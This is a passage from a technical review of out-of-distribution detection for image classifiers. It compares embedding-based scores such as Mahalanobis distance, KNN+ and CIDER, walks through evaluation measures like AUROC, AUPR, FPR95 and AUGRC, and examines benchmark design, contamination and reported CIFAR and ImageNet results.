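| $(0,3)$ | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The correction discards the second point's unusual value because the second coordinate does not separate the classes. This helps if such values are common noise, but it hurts if they are the only sign of an unseen class. In the two-coordinate example of Winkens and colleagues, the unusual input stood out only in the coordinate that the labels ignored. A detector that subtracts that coordinate would miss the input even if the encoder preserved it.

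The correction also gave little or no benefit on some networks that Ren and colleagues had pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned on the known classes. It lowered AUROC from 94.4% to 93.1% on one such image network. They suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the unhelpful directions.

Ren and colleagues subtract $M_0$, but the published SSD+ score is $M_0$ itself, computed on scaled embeddings. Sehwag and colleagues also found that the directions with the largest variance were the least useful for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found with the datasets swapped. Both findings can be right because the two groups used different training methods and defined variance differently. The useful directions seem to depend on the network and the data, and both groups needed images from unseen classes to identify them.

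### Distance to the k-th nearest embedding and KNN+

Sun and colleagues avoid means and covariances altogether. Their detector stores the training embeddings, sorts them by distance from the new embedding, and uses the distance to the $k$-th in the list:

$$S(x) = r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

They call the method KNN when the encoder comes from cross-entropy training and KNN+ when it comes from SupCon.

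Suppose a new gull picture has cosines of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 with its three nearest training embeddings, and a frog picture has cosines of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. With $k=2$ the gull scores 0.45 and the frog 0.95, so the frog looks more unusual. With $k=3$ the gull scores 1.10 and the frog 1.00, so the gull looks more unusual, because it has only two close neighbours and its third is in another part of the sphere. A large $k$ can therefore make members of a small group look anomalous. With a very small $k$, a single stray training image can make an unseen input look normal.

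Sun and colleagues tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Each is below the dataset's number of training images per class (5,000, 500 and about 1,200, respectively). When they kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best $k$ fell to 10. The exact value may matter little when classes are compact. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CIDER, reports similar performance for values from 10 to 500.

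The method does not assume any particular shape for the classes. It does assume that unseen inputs land where training embeddings are sparse. With $n$ training embeddings of $m$ numbers each, the distance gives an estimate of the density of training data around $z$,

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{\,m-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. This is too unstable to use as a probability. For $m=512$, the size in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a distance 1% longer lowers the estimate by a factor of about 160. The detector needs only the order of the distances, which the formula preserves.

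Sun and colleagues also proved that thresholding this distance gives the same decisions as an optimal classifier built on the estimated density. They assumed that unseen inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training data are rare, which may not be true with a real encoder.

### Cosine with the nearest prototype

The simplest of these scores keeps one vector per class, the prototype $p_c$, usually the class mean scaled to length one. The score is

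$$S(x) = 1 - \max_c\, p_c^\top z .$$

This fits a model in which the density of class $c$ on the sphere is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,p_c^\top z)$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly the class gathers around its prototype. Ming and colleagues use this model in CIDER's training loss, with the same $\kappa$ for every class. This version assumes that all classes are equally tight and each spreads equally in every direction. The SupCon clusters that Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured were not equally tight, so one threshold on the cosine would be too strict for the widest classes or too lenient for the tightest.

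A prototype can also lie where there are no training embeddings. Suppose half of a class sits 40 degrees to one side of its prototype and half 40 degrees to the other. An input exactly at the prototype gets the best possible score of 0, although the nearest training embedding is 0.68 away, while an ordinary member of the class gets 0.23. The nearest-neighbour score would rank the two inputs in the opposite order.

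CIDER updates its prototypes during training with a running average, which avoids recomputing the mean of every class each time the encoder changes. For detection, Ming and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour distance by default.

### Setting the threshold

Choosing the threshold requires no examples of unseen classes. Sehwag and colleagues set aside part of the known data as a calibration set, score it, and choose the threshold that accepts the required share of it. To accept 95% of 1,000 held-out bird pictures, the builder sorts their scores and puts $\lambda$ between the 950th and the 951st. The detector will wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary birds, but this procedure doesn't measure how many frogs it will catch.

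The calibration images must be new to the encoder. Training pulls the embeddings of training images towards their class, so they score lower than new images of the same kind, and a stored training image is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero. A threshold set on training images would therefore flag too many ordinary inputs. Calibrating on 1,000 images will usually put the true acceptance rate within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, but with 100 images the margin is over four points.

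The 5% rate also depends on the mix of groups. Suppose pictures of waterbirds on land make up 1% of the calibration pictures, and the detector flags 40% of those pictures but 5% overall. If their share rises to 25% and nothing else changes, the detector will flag about 13% of all bird pictures.

Even when a detector's threshold is set from known data alone, its other settings often depend on examples of unseen classes, so those examples can account for part of its performance. Zhang and colleagues tune settings such as $k$ on separate validation images of known and unseen classes, and use different unseen classes in the test. They note that several earlier studies, including one by Lee and colleagues, tuned on the test samples themselves, which makes results look better than they should.

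All of these scores judge each input alone. Feng and colleagues point out that this ignores information in the other test inputs. Their method scores a batch together by finding the closest overall match between the test embeddings and the training embeddings, and it treats an input as unusual if its share of the match is spread over many training images. The OODD method of Yang and colleagues instead keeps a running store of the most suspicious test embeddings and raises the score of inputs that resemble them. With either method, an input's score depends on which other inputs are tested.

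### Memory and time

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. With embeddings of 2,048 numbers at four bytes each, the storage works out as follows:

| Score | What the detector stores | Size |
|---|---|---:|
| Nearest prototype | 1,000 prototypes | 8 MB |
| SSD+ as published | one mean and one covariance matrix | 17 MB |
| Mahalanobis to class means | 1,000 means and one matrix | 25 MB |
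| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus another mean and matrix | 42 MB |
| $k$-th nearest, 1% sample | 12,000 embeddings | 98 MB |
| $k$-th nearest, full set | 1.2 million embeddings | 9.8 GB |

The 1% sample works almost as well as the full set. In the ImageNet test by Sun and colleagues, KNN+ accepted 39.2% of images from unseen classes with the sample and 38.5% with the full set, again at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images.

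They also measured the time per image, which was 7.0 milliseconds for a score read from the classifier's output, 10.5 for KNN+ with the full set, 7.0 for KNN+ with the sample, and 28.3 for SSD+. The SSD+ time probably reflects how the Mahalanobis distance was implemented. Computing each of 1,000 class distances separately takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, but transforming the embedding once with the inverse covariance and then comparing it with transformed means takes about 6 million.

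Yang and colleagues timed only the steps after the encoder. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score took 30.2 seconds for the whole test, about 21 times as long as a score read from the classifier's outputs. If the encoder accounts for most of the total time, this is compatible with the small difference that Sun and colleagues found.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs

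A detector can also skip the stored embeddings and use the classifier's outputs, called logits, which are the numbers $f_1,\dots,f_K$ that it computes for the $K$ labels. The oldest common baseline converts the logits to probabilities and flags inputs whose highest probability is low:

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_c \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} .$$

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) introduced another score, the energy, which *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) writes as

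$$S(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{f_c} .$$

The highest probability and the energy score can give different results. Logits of 10 and 8 give a highest probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 2 and 0, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The energies are −10.1 and −2.1, so the second input is more unusual according to the energy score.

These scores need no memory beyond the classifier and almost no extra time. However, a SupCon encoder has no logits until someone trains a linear layer on it, and that layer discards information. In the bird classifier, it would reduce 2,048 numbers to two, so a frog's embedding could differ from every bird's in a direction that changes neither logit. A score computed from the embedding can still use that direction.

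## How detection performance is measured

A detection score ranks inputs from ordinary to unusual. To evaluate the ranking, researchers score a test set that mixes images of known classes with images of unseen classes, and check how well the scores separate the two groups. They usually report AUROC, AUPR and FPR95.

### Three measures on 24 images

Suppose the bird classifier's test set has 20 birds and four frogs, and the detector ranks them as follows:

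| Rank | Score | Image |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | frog |
| 2 | 0.85 | bird |
| 3 | 0.80 | bird |
| 4 | 0.70 | frog |
| 5 | 0.60 | frog |
| 6 | 0.50 | bird |
| 7 | 0.40 | frog |
| 8 to 24 | below 0.40 | 17 birds |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of frogs flagged against the share of birds flagged as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a random frog scores higher than a random bird, which we can calculate by counting pairs. The four frogs score higher than 20, 18, 18 and 17 of the 20 birds. That makes 73 of the 80 possible pairs, for an AUROC of 91%. Random scores would give 50%.

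AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are frogs, and recall is the share of frogs that are flagged. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each frog's rank. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/7, which average 67%. Random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%, the share of frogs in the test set.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its value depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution images count as positive, and researchers do not agree on this.

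### Two meanings of FPR95

Ming and colleagues, who introduced CIDER, count images from known classes as positive. They set the threshold to accept 95% of these images, and FPR95 is the share of images from unseen classes that it also accepts. In the example, a threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 accepts 19 of the 20 birds and three of the four frogs, so FPR95 is 75%.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues count unseen images as positive. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unseen images, and their FPR95 is the share of known images flagged at that threshold. Catching at least 95% of four frogs means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 0.40. That threshold also flags three of the 20 birds, so FPR95 is 15%.

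The two values come from different points on the same ROC curve, so knowing one is not enough to calculate the other. They are equal if the scores of known and unseen images are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Suppose instead that known images have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while unseen images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The detector then accepts 25% of unseen images at the first threshold, but flags 61% of known images at the second. Its AUROC is 91%. With equal standard deviations and the same AUROC, both values would be 40%.

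Both versions are in current use. In May 2026, *What Information Matters?* (2026) reported the share of known inputs flagged, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reported the share of unseen inputs accepted. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), counted known images as positive. Its successor reversed this convention, and with it the meaning of the number.

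The choice also affects whether anyone could use the threshold in practice. Unlike a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, one that catches 95% of unseen images requires scores for unseen images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets its threshold from the scores of the test anomalies. This is legitimate for comparing detectors, but a developer who does not know which anomalies the system will encounter cannot set a threshold this way.

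AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the labels and reversing the order of the scores leaves the same 73 pairs correctly ordered. AUPR changes depending on which class is treated as positive. With birds as the positive class, it is 98% in the example, but even random scores would give 83%.

### When unseen inputs are rare

Many test sets contain about as many images from unseen classes as from known ones, but in use, unseen classes may be rare. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, 1% of them from unseen classes. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs and 47% of unseen ones, the average that Ming and colleagues report for CIDER trained on CIFAR-100. The detector would then reject 495 known inputs and 53 unseen ones.

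| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unseen classes | 53 | 47 | 100 |
| Known classes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All inputs | 548 | 9,452 | 10,000 |

Only 53 of the 548 alarms are correct, or 9.7%. With equal numbers of known and unseen inputs, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 91% of its alarms. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unseen and the detector flags a share $t$ of unseen inputs and a share $f$ of known ones, the precision is

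$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} .$$

Even a detector that caught all 100 unseen inputs at this false-alarm rate would be correct in only 17% of its alarms. If a detector caught 53 unseen inputs, it could flag at most 53 known inputs, about 0.5% of them, for at least half of its alarms to be correct. That requires a much stricter threshold, at which this detector would catch fewer than 53 unseen inputs.

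Whether 10% precision is acceptable depends on the consequences of an alarm. A person might easily check 548 photographs, but an automatic brake would be useless if nine out of ten activations were mistaken.

AUROC and both versions of FPR95 do not depend on how rare unseen inputs are, because they are computed from proportions within each kind of input. *What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can therefore look too optimistic when unseen inputs are rare, and recommends AUPR for such cases. In the 24-image example, replacing each bird with ten birds of the same score leaves AUROC at 91% but cuts AUPR from 67% to 33%.

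AUPR depends on the proportion of unseen images in the test set, which may be very different from the proportion in use. OpenOOD v1.5 tests ImageNet detectors with 45,000 known images. One of its unseen sets has 49,000 images and another has 5,879, so random scores would get an AUPR of about 52% on the first and 12% on the second. AUPR values from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

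### How researchers assemble a benchmark

The usual recipe is to train on one public dataset and use other datasets, with different classes, as the source of unseen images. Zhang and colleagues use these combinations, among others:

| Known classes | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
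| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers and Places365 scenes. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of objects, and SSB-hard consists of classes from the larger collection that ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from.

When two datasets come from different sources, a detector can succeed by using differences in image style instead of content. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 avoid most of this problem because both come from one larger collection. Researchers in open set recognition avoid it by splitting a single dataset, for example into six known and four unseen CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues object that such splits leave too few classes to represent real use.

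"Near" and "far" are meant to separate unseen images that resemble the known classes from those that clearly do not. Zhang and colleagues sort the CIFAR test sets by content, with photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. Because ImageNet's classes are too varied for this, Zhang and colleagues sort its test sets by how badly existing detectors do on them. The finding that near-OOD images are harder to detect on ImageNet therefore follows from how the groups were defined.

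Papers also use the labels "near" and "far" differently. *FlowCon* (2024) describes CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as a mixture of the two. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that "near" is misleading, because a blurred or otherwise altered image of a known class is even nearer to the training data, and detection research rarely tests on such images.

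### Measuring how near is near

Winkens and colleagues proposed a numerical measure, the confusion log probability (CLP). They train several classifiers on the known and unseen classes together, then see how often these classifiers mistake unseen images for known classes:

$$\mathrm{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in K} c_k(x)\right).$$

Here $D$ is the set of unseen test images, $K$ is the set of known classes, and $c_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ for image $x$, averaged over the classifiers. A CLP of −1 means the classifiers give the known classes a total probability of 37% on average, and a CLP of −7 means 0.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the individual CIFAR-100 classes cover roughly this range. Leopards are near the known data because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees are far from it.

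CLP requires labelled training images of the unseen classes, so it can describe a benchmark but cannot help a detector once it is in use. It is also a continuous scale with no natural boundary between near and far, and Keshtmand and colleagues chose the cut-off by hand when they used it to sort pairs of datasets.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, avoid training new classifiers by using CLIP, an existing model trained to match images with captions. They compute CLIP embeddings of the known and unseen datasets and compare them in four ways:

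- the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets of embeddings;
- the kernel inception distance, which compares the two sets through similarities between pairs of images;
- the angle between an unseen image and the nearest known class average;
- the similarity between an unseen image and text descriptions of the known classes.

K-means clustering then sorts the datasets into near, middle and far groups, using the four values for each dataset. A dataset's group depends on the known data. House numbers fall in the middle group when the known data is CIFAR, but in the far group when it is Tiny ImageNet.

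Three versions of CLIP ordered the datasets similarly on the first three measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.83, but their orderings differed on the text measure. The number of groups is less certain than this ordering. With only six unseen datasets, any split into four or more groups left at least one group with a single dataset. On ImageNet, the same selection rule favoured two groups. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also caution that CLIP may capture fine distinctions poorly, such as those between aircraft variants, and that its distances may not match the mistakes made by the classifier being tested.

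How OOD images are grouped can change which detectors appear to perform best. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors were statistically tied on far-OOD images under a two-way split. Under the three-way split, one detector performed best in the middle group and two others performed best in the far group.

### Faults in the test sets

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers shrink larger photographs to match. Two widely used sets, made from the LSUN scene collection and ImageNet, contain visible resizing artefacts, which a detector can find without recognising anything in the picture. *CSI* (Tack and colleagues, 2020) tested on corrected versions with 10,000 images each, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the faulty sets from OpenOOD v1.5. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier still use the resized LSUN images.

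In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked for known classes in the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. They inspected 400 random images from each set and counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---:|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
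| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class names, since Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. The rest is incidental, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

These images limit measured performance. Suppose a perfect detector treats the 59.5% of Places images with known objects like any other known images and accepts 95% of them. Its FPR95, as Ming and colleagues define it, would be 57%. On SSB-hard, its AUROC would be about 79%, because it would rank the truly unseen images perfectly but the 41.6% contaminated with known objects only at chance level. The real limit is probably less severe, since an image with a small known object in the background may still look unusual.

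Contamination also penalises better models. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong network recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and accepted the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker network misclassified it as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as correct. When the researchers removed the contaminated images from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for a score based on the highest class probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

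Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses ImageNet-OOD, a manually curated set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO but keeps SSB-hard and Textures, so some of the contamination still affects its ImageNet averages.

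Some methods leak test information by both tuning and training on the out-of-distribution test images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related fault in the first version of OpenOOD. The outlier images it supplied for training shared classes with the test images, so those classes were no longer unseen. Version 1.5 corrects this, but some leakage of style may remain because its validation images for CIFAR come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the test sets.

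**Selective and saturated tests.** Yang, Wang and colleagues note that some papers report results only on datasets where their method does well. They also point to benchmarks where scores already exceed 99%, so a further gain of 0.2 points means little.

### Measures that also count the classifier's errors

Detection measures ignore whether the classifier's label is correct, so a detector gets credit for accepting an image of a duck in a forest even when the classifier has mislabelled the duck as a landbird. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this defeats the stated purpose of much detection research, which is to catch a classifier's failures. They recommend a measure from selective classification, where a classifier can withhold a label when its confidence is low.

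AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted inputs that it labels wrongly. AURC averages selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. If a classifier has two labels, both for birds, an accepted frog always counts as an error because neither label fits it. An accepted bird counts as an error only if it gets the wrong label.

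Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that AURC gives too much weight to the errors made with the highest confidence. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, including rejected ones, before averaging. The difference shows up with just four predictions, one of them wrong:

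| Confidence rank of the wrong prediction | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 4 (least confident) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each step up the ranking adds the same amount to AUGRC, but the last step adds three times as much to AURC as the first. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a case where the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC. A few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images decided the comparison. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

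AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy and $\text{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A classifier with 90% accuracy and an $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.014. One with 80% accuracy and a better $\text{AUROC}_f$ of 0.95 has an AUGRC of 0.028. Averaged over thresholds, the second system lets through twice as many errors, even though it is better at ranking them.

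Both measures depend on the share of unseen inputs in the test set. If half of the inputs are unseen, $a$ cannot exceed 0.5, and AUGRC is at least 0.125 even with perfect detection. When testing on new classes, both Jaeger and colleagues and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier remove misclassified known images to focus on the unseen classes. The remaining errors are all unseen images, so the classifier's mistakes on known classes need a separate test.

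### What a high AUROC leaves open

A high AUROC means that a detector ranks one collection of unseen images above one collection of known images. Winkens and colleagues call the selection of unseen images "a subjective design choice". Bitterwolf and colleagues add that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might appear in use, so a benchmark average does not estimate performance on the next unseen class. They also tested detectors on simple synthetic images of the kind a camera failure might produce. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy images, particularly methods that did well on natural photographs.

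An average can also obscure large differences between test sets. CIDER's 47% average includes 16% on LSUN scenes and 80% on Places365. If the 100 unseen inputs in the base-rate example resembled Places365, the detector would catch only about 20 of them, and 4% of its alarms would be correct.

AUROC also does not show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), which tests an agent that looks for visual anomalies, lists threshold transfer and false alarms at high recall among the properties that can fail independently of AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* found that in its harder settings, the best detector depended on whether performance was measured by AUROC, false alarms or detection delay.

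A detector can have a high AUROC even if it fails completely on a small known group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If they were equally rare in the test set, a detector could rank all of them as more likely to be out-of-distribution than every frog and still reach an AUROC of 98.8%, provided it ranked all other birds below the frogs.

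## How well supervised contrastive embeddings detect unseen classes

Keshtmand and colleagues isolated the effect of SupCon on detection by changing only the training loss. They trained ResNet-50 networks with cross-entropy, MoCo or SupCon, each for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) with the same batch size. Every network produced embeddings of 128 numbers scaled to length one.

They tried two detection scores on every network. One was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, with a separate covariance matrix for each class. The other was a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely the training embeddings surround an input and ignores their labels. Some of the AUROC values, in per cent, were:

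| Known and unseen data | Score | Cross-entropy | MoCo | SupCon |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| | Density | 88.3 | 57.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 73.1 | 61.4 | 74.6 |
| | Density | 72.6 | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Mahalanobis | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| | Density | 95.0 | 57.4 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | Mahalanobis | 85.8 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
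| | Density | 85.3 | 56.7 | 82.8 |

Whether SupCon improves detection depends on the score used. The full experiment covered 16 pairs of datasets. With the Mahalanobis score, SupCon beat cross-entropy on 14 pairs and was the best of the three on 11. With the density score, cross-entropy was best on 10 pairs and SupCon on 5, with one tie.

Comparing the networks under a single score can also exaggerate the difference between them, because each loss may work best with a different score. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unseen data, SupCon leads by 2.7 points under the Mahalanobis score, but by 1.9 points when each network uses its better score of the two. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unseen data, cross-entropy leads by 3.0 points when each network uses its better score.

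MoCo did badly with the density score, probably because training without labels does not cluster images by class. The Mahalanobis score uses class labels at test time, and with it MoCo became competitive on several dataset pairs. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that training without labels can work for detecting unseen inputs that differ plainly from the known classes, but that detecting similar inputs requires labels. In one exception, MoCo scored 39.8%, worse than chance, at detecting MNIST digits after training on CIFAR-100, though it scored 98.8% after training on CIFAR-10.

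### How CIDER spreads the classes

SupCon was a loss for classification that detection researchers borrowed. Ming and colleagues designed CIDER for detection. It keeps SupCon's encoder, projection head and two altered views of each image, but compares embeddings with class prototypes instead of with one another. Its loss has two parts. The compactness loss pulls each embedding $z_i$ towards the prototype of its own class, $p_{c(i)}$:

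$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top p_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_i^\top p_j/\tau)} .$$

This is cross-entropy with prototypes in place of a classifier's learned weights. The dispersion loss pushes the $K$ prototypes away from each other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(p_i^\top p_j/\tau) .$$

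CIDER's total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}$. At its temperature of 0.1, the dispersion loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ would be 2.5 if every pair of prototypes were 75.5 degrees apart, and 0.4 if every pair were 87.5 degrees apart.

The prototypes follow the images. Whenever the program processes an image of class $c$, it moves that class's prototype slightly towards the image's embedding and rescales it to length one:

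$$p_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\bigl(\alpha\,p_c + (1-\alpha)\,z\bigr).$$

An image's influence on its class prototype halves after about 14 more images of that class when $\alpha = 0.95$, the better setting for CIFAR-10, and after one more when $\alpha = 0.5$, which worked best on CIFAR-100. Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes like ordinary network weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised the share of unseen-class images mistaken for known classes by about five percentage points and made the results less stable.

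Neither part of the loss is enough by itself for both detection and classification. With the dispersion loss alone, a network trained on CIFAR-100 classified only 2% of images correctly and detected unseen classes little better than chance, because nothing pulled the image embeddings toward their prototypes. The compactness loss alone gave 75.2% accuracy, almost the same as the full method.

The case for spreading the classes rests on an assumption about where unseen inputs land. Ming and colleagues expect them to fall between known classes, for example a fox between the cats and the dogs. They measured the angles on CIFAR-10, in degrees:

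| Training | Between class prototypes | From a known image to its own prototype | Extra distance of unseen images from the nearest prototype |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17 | 24.53 | 12.04 |
| SupCon | 75.50 | 22.08 | 29.86 |
| CIDER | 87.53 | 21.35 | 42.51 |

An input exactly halfway between two prototypes is half their angle from each. That is 38 degrees for SupCon and 44 for CIDER, while a typical known image is 22 and 21 degrees from its prototype, respectively. A fox halfway between the cat and dog prototypes would therefore be farther from the nearest prototype than a typical known image by about 22 degrees with CIDER, compared with 16 with SupCon. But if the encoder places foxes among the cats, moving the cats away from the dogs moves the foxes too and doesn't make them easier to detect.

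CIDER aims for the same arrangement of classes as SupCon's own minimum, which would put ten classes 96 degrees apart. SupCon training reaches this geometry only in part, and CIDER's dispersion loss mainly brings the network closer to it. The wider angles did little for detection on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the researchers measured them, but the high scores there left little room for improvement. AUROC was 97.4% for SSD+, 97.2% for KNN+ and 97.3% for CIDER.

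### CIDER on CIFAR-100

The larger improvement came on CIFAR-100. Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks and tested them on five sets of unseen images. FPR95 is the share of unseen images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of known ones.

| Detector | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | AUROC on LSUN | AUROC on Places365 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest class probability | 83.12 | 75.27 | 75.28 | 74.21 |
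| SSD+ | 67.16 | 85.90 | 85.18 | 79.90 |
| KNN+ | 60.22 | 86.14 | 89.30 | 77.58 |
| CIDER | 46.89 | 87.67 | 96.33 | 73.43 |

KNN+ and CIDER use the same nearest-neighbour score and the same number of training epochs, so the difference between their results reflects the loss. The comparison with the softmax score (the highest class probability) is harder to interpret because that network was trained with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, while the contrastive networks were trained for 500.

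CIDER's FPR95, the share of unseen images it accepts, was 13 points lower than KNN+'s, but its AUROC was only 1.5 points higher. Much of the lead comes from LSUN, where CIDER accepted 16% of unseen images, compared with 49% for KNN+. On Places365, both accepted about 80%, and CIDER's AUROC was lower than that of the softmax score.

Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised AUROC on LSUN from 85.8% to 96.3% but lowered it on Places365 from 79.6% to 73.4%. The average over all five test sets rose by two points, but the average over the four sets other than LSUN fell slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%. The evidence that dispersion helps in general is therefore weaker than the five-set average suggests. Three repeated runs gave similar averages, although the Places365 result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

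### CIDER in the OpenOOD benchmark

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested CIDER alongside about 40 other methods, with a separate average for near-OOD and far-OOD images. These are its AUROC values next to those of the softmax score on an ordinary cross-entropy network:

| Known data | Near: softmax | Near: CIDER | Far: softmax | Far: CIDER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 90.71 | 90.73 | 94.71 |
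| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 73.10 | 77.76 | 80.49 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 80.58 | 90.13 | 90.66 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 | 68.97 | 85.23 | 92.18 |

ImageNet-1K is the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 contains 200 of those classes. CIDER did better than the softmax score on far-OOD images in all four cases. On near-OOD images, it did better only with CIFAR-10 and was about seven points worse with CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The near-OOD results for ImageNet include SSB-hard, which contains many images of known classes. These images lower every detector's measured performance, but they do not obviously favour the softmax score over CIDER.

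A stricter comparison scores both cross-entropy and CIDER networks by nearest-neighbour distance. With CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network reached 90.64% on near-OOD images and 92.96% on far-OOD ones. CIDER's training added almost nothing to the near-OOD result and nearly two points to the far-OOD one. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER gained two points on far-OOD images but lost two on near-OOD ones. On ImageNet-200, it scored lower than cross-entropy on both.

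The best ImageNet-1K results came from cross-entropy networks with other detection scores. One such score, ASH, removes part of an image's internal activations and rescales the rest before computing the energy. With a network trained on heavily altered images, ASH reached 82.16% on near-OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues found that special training helped on the small CIFAR datasets but not on ImageNet, and that no method was best everywhere.

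Some methods train the network with outliers. Outlier exposure uses real images from other classes, and on CIFAR-100 it raised near-OOD AUROC to 88.30%. However, its outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets, and it reached only 81.41% on far-OOD images. NPOS, which creates artificial outliers, scored 78.35% on near-OOD images with CIFAR-100, five points above CIDER but still below the softmax score.

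### Why the two evaluations disagree

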